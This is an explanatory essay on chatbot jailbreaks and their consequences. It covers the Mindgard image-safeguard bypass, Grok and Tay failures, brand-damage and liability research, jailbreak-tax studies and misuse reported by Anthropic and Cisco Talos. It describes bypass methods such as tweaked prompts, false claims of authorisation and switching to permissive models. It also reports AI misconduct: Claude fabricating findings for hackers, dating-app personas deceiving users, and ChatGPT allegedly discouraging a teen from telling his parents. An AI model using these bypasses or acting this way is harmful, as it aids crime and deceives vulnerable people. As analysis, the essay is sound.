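The case the BBC reported in June 2026 was more serious, since many of the outputs would be unsuitable in almost any consumer product. Mindgard, a British security startup, slightly altered a prompt that people had been sharing online for its funny results. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, responded with gory and sexualised pictures. One showed a dead young woman with blood on her face and body. Another showed a young woman tied up and gagged in a dirty room, looking frightened. Others contained nudity and sexual posing. All the people pictured were AI-generated adults. However, Mindgard said a separate technique could still put real people's faces on nude bodies, even after OpenAI said it had fixed the problem.

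The researchers were testing ChatGPT's image safeguards, but they didn't specify in their prompt what the pictures should show. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, called it a "perfectly innocent-looking instruction". The case doesn't fit Xu and colleagues' formal definition well, because there was no harmful request to compare the result with. It is still a jailbreak in the everyday sense, but someone who typed the same words hoping for a funny picture would have been a victim of the failure rather than an attacker.

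Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers think OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added more safeguards against this type of prompt, but with a few more small changes, the prompt still produced worrying images.

Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in alarming results, but the BBC saw some of the images and OpenAI treated the problem as real in its response. A month later, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the prompt also worked on Grok, the chatbot now owned by SpaceXAI, which produced images of nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, thinks ChatGPT's pictures reflect the material OpenAI trained it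 on.

### Bad outputs that needed little or no jailbreak

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Many of them had found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to, so some of the worst posts were the users' own words. Babakov and colleagues attribute Tay's behaviour to its training on user data and list similar failures by other chatbots. Luda Lee, a Korean chatbot, insulted sexual minorities and people with disabilities, and the Russian bank Tinkoff's bot, Oleg, advised a customer to have her fingers cut off.

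Bots can pick up bad language without anyone attacking them. The developers of a Russian voice robot that answers calls for apartment management companies found that it had learned to swear after a month of talking to residents, who presumably weren't trying to manipulate it (www1.ru, 2026). A jailbreak normally affects only one conversation, but a bot that learns from its users can repeat one person's abuse to someone else.

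Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 had a different cause. Grok, which then belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Over several hours it praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model. The change was live for about 16 hours and added instructions not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too easy to manipulate.

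xAI's own instructions had already pushed Grok towards giving offence, so the users who baited it had much less to get past than Amadon did with ChatGPT. This is better described as a failure by the deployer, which some users then exploited. Grok's output was also far nastier than anything the Chevrolet bot wrote, even though Bakke and Fraser had worked harder for theirs, so the nastiness of a reply is a poor guide to how much circumvention it took.

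### Why news reports blur the difference

A screenshot of a chatbot swearing usually doesn't show whether the user spent three hours on it or asked once. It may leave out earlier messages, and it never shows the system prompt. Without knowing what the deployer told the bot to avoid, a reporter can't say whether the user got around a safeguard or whether there was none. "Jailbreak" is a convenient word for either case, as are "hack" and "trick", which appeared in headlines about the Chevrolet bot.

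The companies involved also influence how these incidents are described. If a company says that someone attacked its chatbot, as Sierra did after the Gap incident and Fullpath did in 2023, the user seems mostly at fault. DPD instead blamed an update, which made the problem sound temporary. Either explanation is more comfortable than admitting that the bot had never been ready for the public. Security firms have the opposite incentive, because jailbreaking a famous product is good publicity for the tests they sell.

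The obvious check is to make the same request plainly and see whether the chatbot refuses, as GZERO Media did with explosives. This works only until the deployer changes the bot, which tends to happen quickly. When The Autopian tried the Chevrolet bot about a day after the first reports, the bot would discuss only cars, and the magazine said it could not prove that the screenshots were real. By then, only Fullpath's logs could show what people had typed and how often the bot had refused.

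## How does an embarrassing output damage the company behind the chatbot?

Simon Willison calls it a "screenshot attack" when someone tricks a model into saying something embarrassing and publishes the image. The reply alone does the company almost no harm, because only the person who asked for it has read it. It damages the brand only if other people see it, connect it with the company and think less of the company.

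### From a chat window to a headline

The first step is getting the reply. McCallum (2023), in *Risk Management for AI Chatbots*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, warned companies that bored, mischievous or fame-seeking people would try to break their chatbots and post the results "as trophies". A company's bot is a tempting target because a corporate assistant saying something strange is funny. Attempts also cost almost nothing, and replies vary by chance. Suppose a bot gives way once in every thousand attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

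1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 3,000 attempts, roughly the number in The Autopian's headline about the Chevrolet dealer's bot, this comes to 95%. A bot can therefore serve ordinary customers reliably and still produce an embarrassing output that someone screenshots.

The user then chooses what to publish. The screenshot may leave out the messages that led to the reply, but it usually shows the company's name or logo, so readers know whose chatbot it was.

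If the post spreads, a news outlet can write a story from the screenshot and a comment from the company. By then the company has usually switched off or restricted the bot, as DPD and Fullpath did. That prevents further screenshots but also confirms that something went wrong and gives reporters a second event to cover.

Readers have no good way to check whether a screenshot is real. Anyone can edit one, and a genuine one may be impossible to reproduce. McCallum points out that the same prompt can get different answers each time, so a polite reply to a second user doesn't prove that the first user made up the rude one. The company can check its logs, but it has an obvious interest in the result, and publishing a customer's conversation could cause new problems.

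### Whom do people blame?

Readers can see which company deployed a chatbot, but the chat window doesn't show who trained the model or which vendor connected it to the website. When a single dealer's bot accepted $1 for a Tahoe, HotHardware's headline called it a "Chevy AI Bot", so the car maker shared in the embarrassment over a chatbot it didn't run.

People also seem to think the deployer deserves the blame. YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who was most to blame when a company's chatbot gave inaccurate information. Most (54%) chose the company using the chatbot, while 26% chose the chatbot's developer and only 3% chose the customers. According to Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests*, 71% said companies should generally be responsible for wrong information from their chatbots, slightly fewer than said the same about human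 customer service staff (76%) and company websites (79%). Opinion varied by country, from 57% in France to 81% in the UK.

However, the survey asked about wrong information, which a customer can receive after asking an honest question. In a jailbreak, the user wants the bad output, and there is some evidence that people take this into account.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. They then rated how much the user and the AI were to blame, from 0 to 100. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the AI's rating averaged 73.7 and the user's 49.7. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the user's average rose to 86.7 and the AI's fell to 47.4.

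Bank theft is very different from a rude poem, but the result suggests why it matters when screenshots leave out the user's prompts. A reader who sees only the reply may assume that the chatbot came up with it, but could blame the user instead if the screenshot showed the user dictating it.

Knowing that the company was careless can also lead people to attribute less of the harm to the user. In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado took the version where the user asked only for money and added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Participants then rated the user significantly lower as a cause of the theft, while their view of the AI hardly changed.

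People who blame a chatbot don't necessarily transfer that blame to the company that deployed it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans acting as mock jurors to divide the fault for accidental harms, such as the loss of business data, among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, jurors moved some of its share to the victim or the user.

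Much of this was rescaling. A juror who had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI could remove the AI's share and keep the other three in proportion by raising them to about 12%, 47% and 41%. After allowing for rescaling, Nguyen and colleagues still found that blame had shifted towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments. People may take more care in assigning legal fault, which the study measured, than in forming an opinion of a brand.

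Some people find a chatbot's bad behavior funny. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered several scenes of an AI behaving badly towards a person, and in every scene some of them also found fault with the person. They asked why the user hadn't walked away or switched to another model. One participant called a scene "funnier than bad" because the person kept playing along. Others blamed the programmer or developer, whom they saw as the source of whatever the technology did.

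Audiences therefore probably blame a user who provokes a bad output, provided they know about the provocation. This needn't conflict with the 3% in YouGov's survey, since the customers in that question hadn't done anything to cause the error. A company therefore has a good reason to make the full conversation public when a user has worked hard to get a screenshot of a bad output.

### What happens to people's opinion of the brand?

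The most detailed experiments on this question predate ChatGPT. In *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021), participants read about a company's mistake and were told that either an algorithm or a person had made it. They were generally more forgiving of the brand when an algorithm was at fault. In one test, 403 participants read about an investment firm that had lost its customers' money. They rated the firm 4.55 on average if an algorithm had made the error and 3.63 if a manager had, with higher numbers meaning a better opinion.

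Another of their tests is closer to an embarrassing chatbot reply, because the mistake was offensive text. An electronics retailer had run a charity campaign with a headline about destroying "the Chinese Virus", then apologised and changed it. The 157 participants could donate some of their $1.50 payment to the charity through the retailer. Those who read that the retailer had used algorithms to design the advertisement gave 21 cents on average, while those who read that managers had designed it gave 8 cents.

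Srinivasan and Abi think the reaction depends on how much of a mind people see in whoever made the mistake. People see an algorithm as less able to form intentions and act on them, so they hold it less responsible and react less badly to the brand. If that is right, anything that makes an algorithm seem more human should make people less forgiving. The researchers tested four such features, each in a different story, so the ratings below are comparable only within a row.

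| Feature that makes the algorithm seem more human | Brand rating after an error by an algorithm without it | With it | After an error by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human name ("Charles") | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Machine learning | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Interaction with the customer | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| A task that calls for subjective judgment | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 |

The brand did no better than if a person had made the mistake when the program had any of the first three features, and significantly worse when it had the fourth. A customer service chatbot uses machine learning, interacts with customers and often has a human name, so its owner probably shouldn't expect much forgiveness. *Sorry, Siri*, a university news article by Brooks, reports Srinivasan's advice that companies should be more vigilant, and plan for damage control, when they give a program a name and a personality,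 as Microsoft did with Tay.

Later marketing research supports this. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, a Harvard Business Review article, describes five attitudes that affect how consumers react to AI failures. One is that they judge humanised AI more harshly. They also blame companies more if they exaggerate what their AI can do, and after one failure they lose trust in other AI systems. An embarrassing output from one company's chatbot might therefore make customers warier of a competitor's.

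These results apply to jailbreaks only with a large qualification, because nobody in Srinivasan and Abi's stories had provoked the algorithm. The same is true of *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, a newer study in which participants in two experiments rated a shop's chatbot lower for service when it invented more of its answers. A customer who gets false product details has a better reason to complain than someone who sees a jailbroken answer in a stranger's screenshot.

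### Does it help to blame the user?

Fullpath and Sierra both responded to bad publicity by pointing to people who had attacked their bots. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) tested a similar response in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*. Their 586 American participants read a news story that blamed the failure of a fictitious airline's chatbot on the airline, the chatbot, its developer or consumers. They then read a statement in which the airline blamed consumers. For half of them, the statement also expressed empathy for customers.

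When the statement expressed no empathy, the airline's reputation averaged 3.96 on a seven-point scale if the news story had also blamed consumers, and 3.46 if it had blamed anyone else. With empathy, the scores were 4.28 and 4.29, so it no longer mattered whom the story had blamed. Blaming users thus seems to harm the company more when the statement lacks empathy and contradicts what people have already read.

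The experiment doesn't show that blaming users is a good idea, because every participant saw the airline do so and none saw it apologize or stay silent. The researchers' smaller study of 58 consumers also found no consensus on who was responsible for a chatbot failure, even though all had read the same report, so a company that blames its users can expect some of the audience to disagree.

The kind of fix a company promises may matter too. Srinivasan and Abi told 368 people about a car maker's recall and its plan to prevent another defect. When an algorithm had caused the defect, the brand scored 4.71 if the company promised more technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised more human supervision. On this evidence, Fullpath's promise of a software update was sensible, at least for public relations.

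### How much does the damage cost?

Many large companies now warn investors about this kind of damage. In *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), the business research group The Conference Board examined annual reports available by August 15, 2025, from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It found that 72% of the companies listed AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. Reputational damage was the most common concern, cited by 38%, while 20% cited cybersecurity.

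Chatbots account for only part of that 38%. The Conference Board counted 42 companies that linked reputational risk to consumer-facing AI, including errors, inappropriate responses and service breakdowns. It counted 45 that worried about AI projects that might disappoint or be hard to integrate, and 24 that mentioned privacy. The 42 companies were not necessarily thinking of jailbreaks, since a chatbot can respond inappropriately even when the user isn't trying to make it do so.

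By December 2025, 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one AI risk, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*. The share has grown rapidly because AI has spread, but also because lawyers write risk disclosures cautiously. *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (National Law Review, 2025) calls the drafting "inherently defensive". A company has good reason to list anything that might go wrong, because investors could later complain that it kept quiet. The counts therefore show that companies consider the damage possible, but they are little evidence of how often it happens or what it costs.

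The consumer experiments also did not track sales or share prices. They measured opinions, small donations and willingness to help a company shortly after people had read about a failure, and did not measure them again a month later. A drop of half a point on a rating scale might lead to lost customers, or it might fade within a day.

The second outcome seems likely in many cases. Most people who laughed at the DPD chatbot's poem were not about to choose a delivery company, and the shop usually makes that choice for the person waiting for a parcel. People could also enjoy the joke without forming any lasting belief about DPD except that its chatbot was bad. A chatbot that praises Hitler is different because people may take its output as evidence of the company's values or carelessness.

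A joke can still do some damage if it confirms an existing complaint. People who already thought badly of DPD's service could read the poem as an admission.

### When a chatbot's words create a legal debt

A company can also owe money because of what its chatbot said, even if the reply was polite. The best-known example, which involved no jailbreak, is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

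In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling after a death in the family. Its chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets there and back at the normal price and applied within days. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, set out on a page the chatbot had linked to in its reply, did not allow applications after travel.

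Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the reply, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the company was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

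Rivers did not enforce the chatbot's statement as a contract. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- The chatbot's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- Air Canada made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- That reliance caused a loss.

Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for the flights and, by the tribunal's calculation, should have paid C$979.48. The tribunal awarded the difference, C$650.88, in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never supplied the relevant ones.

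The ruling has become a standard warning to companies, although its legal weight is modest. It isn't a court decision, according to Business Law Today. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, but still expected many similar cases to follow.

Embarrassment and liability can occur separately. DPD's poem embarrassed the company but promised nothing to anyone, while Air Canada's liability came from a courteous answer that nobody would have shared for laughs. Precautions against one may not help with the other. McCallum advised companies to publish clear terms of service, which may protect them in court, but warned that the public could accuse them of hiding the important parts in the fine print.

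### Would a promise extracted by trickery count?

The tribunal did not have to consider a customer who had manipulated the bot, but under its five requirements for negligent misrepresentation, a claim by Chris Bakke would almost certainly fail. He could hardly say it was reasonable to rely on the Chevrolet bot's "legally binding" offer, since he had dictated those words himself, and he lost nothing by failing to get the car.

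A contract claim would run into a similar problem. Courts in common-law countries generally do not let a buyer take advantage of an offer the buyer knows is a mistake, and offering a new car for a dollar is an obvious mistake.

A believable price would make the case harder. Colin Fraser got the same bot to offer a discount of about 7%, which a dealer might really give. But he had posed as a manager, so he knew that the dealer hadn't agreed to the price. A customer who told no lies and kept haggling until the bot gave in might reasonably believe that the dealer had authorised it to bargain, and the dealer would find it difficult to call ordinary haggling a trick.

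If someone tricked a chatbot and then sued the company over its answer, the result would probably depend on the whole conversation, which the company can usually produce from its logs. The claimant would have to explain the messages missing from their screenshot. Moffatt's screenshot was enough because the chatbot's answer was misleading on its face and Air Canada had admitted this.

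## Do jailbreaks cause harm beyond embarrassment?

In his 2024 post distinguishing jailbreaking from prompt injection, Willison described the screenshot attack as the most common risk of jailbreaking. The worst risk, which he called theoretical, was that a model might help someone commit a crime they couldn't have committed without it. He didn't think he had heard of a real example, and noted that determined criminals already have plenty of other sources of information. In a later newsletter, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he still used "jailbreaking" for attempts to trick a model into doing something embarrassing.

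Nobody has counted screenshot attacks, so the ranking is hard to check. The claim about crime is easier to test because one good example would refute it, and much more evidence has come out since 2024.

### Why a jailbreak might change very little

The harm a jailbreak does depends on uplift, meaning what a model enables a person to do beyond what other available sources already allow. For a particular harm, one could write it as

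uplift = P(harm | jailbroken model and other sources) − P(harm | other sources only)

If a public library holds the same instructions, a jailbreak adds little to the chance of harm, however alarming the transcript looks. People can also download open models whose refusals have already been removed, so a user refused by a commercial chatbot may just use one of those instead. Most serious crimes also require materials and practical skill, which no chatbot can supply.

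In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. For example, an email asking a colleague to open an attachment is innocent or criminal depending on the attachment, which the model that wrote the email may never see. If a model's refusals are a weak barrier to misuse, getting past them matters less.

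A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but rejects the blanket conclusion, arguing that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it. This seems right, since a few requests are suspicious no matter who makes them.

### How good are jailbroken answers?

A dangerous answer also has to be correct to be of much use. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. Judging whether a bomb recipe is correct takes an expert, and even an expert couldn't tell whether the model would have done better without the jailbreak. The researchers therefore made models refuse multiple-choice biology questions and maths problems, which have known answers, and then jailbroke the models.

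For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the refusals Anthropic had already trained into the model. They reworded school maths problems to sound sinister, for instance by asking the model to add up bombs, and it refused most of them. To check that the strange wording wasn't what made the problems hard, they also wrote a version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

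They tried eight kinds of jailbreak. For each one they looked only at the cases where the model had answered, and compared its accuracy there with that of the unrestricted model:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbreaks reduced the models' accuracy by widely varying amounts. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. The most damaging jailbreak, in which another model rewrites the request, removed 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8%. Other jailbreaks had almost no effect on accuracy. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. In one example, a jailbroken model worked through a problem about drug trafficking in detail and arrived at 7 kilograms, when the right answer was 20.

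A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its "tax", the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken. Someone who chose a jailbreak because it reliably got answers could therefore get confident but wrong ones, and might not discover the errors until after relying on them.

The jailbreak tax was a fairly good reason for calm in 2025, but it is a poor one now. Nikolić and colleagues had found that the tax was no smaller for a larger Llama model. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, and found that the tax shrinks as models become more capable. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy on five sets of science questions, while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at full effort, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack lowered Opus's accuracy by only 2%. For each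 jailbreak, the researchers counted the best result from ten ways of asking, as a patient attacker would, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier study. They advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

Neither study measured uplift, meaning how much a jailbroken chatbot helps beyond what other sources already offer. A textbook could answer many of the biology questions, and Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear whether a web search would have done as well. Cases of real misuse are better evidence of uplift.

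### Hackers who misled the model

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few. The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands and carry out long tasks. Anthropic trains Claude not to take part in attacks, so the hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

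Claude then did 80 to 90% of the technical work. In one stage it worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the output and approving the next step. It also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Most of the group's other tools were ordinary open-source software, and a state could presumably have run the same campaign by employing more people. The chatbot therefore mainly saved labour. That still matters, because labour limits how many organisations a team can attack at once, and some of the organisations attacked in this campaign lost private data.

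Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, has since seen similar deception in attackers' logs. AI coding tools leave logs on the computers where people use them, and Talos collected many from people who had been careless with them. In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, Talos reports finding no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied.

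The consequences were sometimes serious. The operators of one automated hacking system compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia. There was little or no sign that a model had refused to help. Another operator described the work to an AI assistant as a hacking competition and had it find recordings from live surveillance cameras, some nearly a day long. Anyone could then watch the recordings without an account.

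It is debatable whether a simple lie of this kind is a jailbreak. It relies on false context, as some jailbreaks do, and gets the model to do something its developer prohibits. But developers want their models to help people who test systems with the owner's permission, and those people make many of the same requests. A model that complies with a liar's request may therefore be working as its developer intended. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies well here, but it isn't reassuring, because the damage is real even if the model could not distinguish the liar from an authorized tester.

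### What happened when models refused

Some of the people in Talos's logs met resistance from the models. A Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When the first model resisted, the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the attacker's AI agent copied an app's database, which held details of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

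Another person was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions for this. The model supplied a basic version before it began to refuse, and from then on the person had to argue for every improvement. The refusals probably did some good, since the person understood little of the code and depended on the model to fix it.

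*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more worrying example of switching models. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The requests came through a service that gave scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The service's developers later began sending such requests to more permissive models, and the research continued.

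Blocking worked better against a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave limited, mostly clerical help. The company doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude.

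The uplift from jailbreaking a leading model is therefore roughly the gap in capability between that model and the best one that would have helped without a jailbreak. The gap was apparently small for the attacker on Telegram and probably larger for the bird flu researcher, who stayed with Claude.

A refusal can also matter when fulfilling the request takes no special knowledge. An operator producing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The people who would have been named may be safer as a result.

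### Misuse that may not have involved a jailbreak

Anthropic's 2026 report covers misuse of every kind, and some of the worst cases provide little evidence about jailbreaking. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play product. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning included the possibility that someone might come to harm, but its replies stayed in character. Claude rarely refused, so the studio had little need to circumvent its safeguards.

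Many of the other users in the report hid their location or used stolen access keys to get around limits on who may use Claude, whereas a jailbreak gets around limits on what Claude will do. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used stolen keys to attack 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records of people's political opinions from one campaign platform. Anthropic describes the damage in detail but says little about whether Claude ever objected.

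Finding AI on a criminal's computer doesn't prove that it contributed to the crime. Talos studied someone who secretly mined cryptocurrency on up to 582 other machines and constantly used AI to manage servers. Nothing in the recovered conversations connected the AI to the mining software.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

Talos and Anthropic draw different conclusions about who benefits. Talos thinks that a person's existing skill largely determines what they can do with AI. Axios' summary of the findings, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), reports that novices could make tools for an attack but struggled to get further. One fairly inexperienced tester had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and gives the lone activist as an example.

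One of Talos's cases suggests how both could be right. A French-speaking operator used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and source code. The system worked through a list of 9,180 internet addresses and collected data from 54 victims, a success rate of about 0.6%. Talos judged the operator to be a novice or intermediate programmer who was better at running a break-in. The AI seems to have supplied the programming skill the operator lacked, which suggests that people with partial expertise may gain the most, since complete beginners don't know what to ask for or how to tell when the model is wrong.

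### Testing the cases

The table shows, for each case, whether the person needed a jailbreak, whether another tool would have worked, and whether harm followed. The answers about other tools are partly guesswork, because nobody can test how a crime would have gone without the AI.

| Case | Jailbreak needed? | Would another tool have served? | Did harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked campaign | Yes, a false account of its purpose | Probably, with more staff | Yes, a handful of break-ins |
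| Surveillance cameras | Probably, a false account of its purpose | Probably, for a skilled person | Yes, access to private recordings |
| Telegram apps | The first model resisted, so the attacker switched | Yes, an uncensored model | Yes, stolen user and wallet records |
| Password theft from 54 victims | Unknown; Talos found no conversations | Perhaps, but more slowly | Yes |
| Activist attacking political groups | Unknown | Perhaps, with a team | Yes, stolen political data |
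| Fake dating profiles | Apparently not | Probably, another role-play model | Yes, deception of thousands of people |
| Chikungunya research | Yes, but the classifier blocked the requests | At least partly, a more permissive model | None known |

None of these is clearly a crime that the person could not have committed otherwise, so Willison's worst case remains hard to document. But that standard is demanding, because a tool that lets one person do the work of ten will probably lead to more crime, even though ten people could always have done the same work. The 2025 campaign already meets the looser standard that jailbreaks have contributed to crimes with real victims.

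### Harm to the user: Raine v. OpenAI

In all the cases above, the user threatened other people, whereas the next case concerns the user's own death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn users and wrongful death.

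In November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

OpenAI also argued that Raine had got around its safeguards (Silberling, 2025, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). According to All Global News' version of the story, it accused him of breaching its terms of service, which forbid this. The parents apparently agree in their complaint that he got past some protections and obtained detailed information about methods of suicide, so the two sides disagree mainly about who was responsible for that.

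The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, alleged in an email quoted in The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safety Before Fatal Suicide Case* that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing. He also said that OpenAI had twice changed its Model Spec to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm, and that the chatbot had discouraged Raine from telling his parents how he felt. If he is right, OpenAI's own choices led to some of the harmful replies, and Raine needed no jailbreak to get them. OpenAI says it has safeguards for sensitive conversations, especially with teenagers, and continues to train ChatGPT to recognise distress.

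Either side could cite the 100 referrals, which suggest that the safeguards worked many times, but also that ChatGPT continued the conversations despite many signs of danger. OpenAI's circumvention argument is, in effect, that the user brought about the result himself, and the Chevrolet dealer could say the same to Chris Bakke about the $1 Tahoe. The argument is less persuasive when the user is a child in distress, because such safeguards exist partly to protect children in that position.

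The argument that the information is available elsewhere is also weaker here. Raine, a teenager, could have found information about suicide from other sources, but the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT talked with him for months and advised him against confiding in his parents, which a web page can't do. Whether those conversations contributed to his death is still disputed. The lawsuit was ongoing in March 2026, according to *Raine v. OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article.

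### The most frequent harm and the greatest expected harm

Willison's ranking was about frequency, and he may well still be right. A company deciding what to guard against also needs to consider severity. For each kind of incident,

expected harm = expected number of incidents × average damage per incident

In an invented example, a thousand embarrassing screenshots cost $5,000 each, or $5 million in total, while a single break-in costs $20 million. Together, the screenshots do a quarter of the damage despite being a thousand times more common.

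Embarrassment also looks more dominant in public evidence than it is, because pranksters publish their results while hackers hide theirs. The public may learn of a crime only if the developer or a security firm finds and reports it. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, limited to those with enough detail to study. About two-thirds (67.3%) had used AI to make tools for attacks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Criminal use is therefore not rare, though a ban doesn't prove that anyone used a jailbreak or suffered a loss.

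Counting past incidents does not help estimate the expected harm from biological weapons, because that harm depends on the small probability of an enormous disaster that has not happened. Reasonable people can disagree about that probability by a factor of a hundred or more.

### How agents change the calculation

A chatbot can only tell someone how to do a thing, while an agent can do much of it for them. This makes little difference to a screenshot attack, because an insult from an agent is no worse than one from a chatbot. It makes a large difference to crime. An attack is worth attempting, in purely financial terms, when

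probability of success × gain > cost

An attack that costs $10,000 in labour and has a 1% chance of success makes sense only if success would bring in more than $1 million. If an agent cuts the cost to $100, the gain only has to exceed $10,000, so many more potential victims become worth attacking. Anthropic makes the same economic argument. It adds that an attack's severity is separate from its autonomy, since a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it investigated.

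An agent also has more chances to fail or be detected than a chatbot giving a single answer. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds 67% of the time, but at 95% per step this falls to 36%. A jailbreak that slightly lowers a model's accuracy could therefore do much more damage to a long task than to a quiz. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, jailbreaks reduced performance on an agent's task by an average of 40%. Long tasks also give account monitoring more to detect, and sustained activity eventually exposed the Chinese campaign in 2025.

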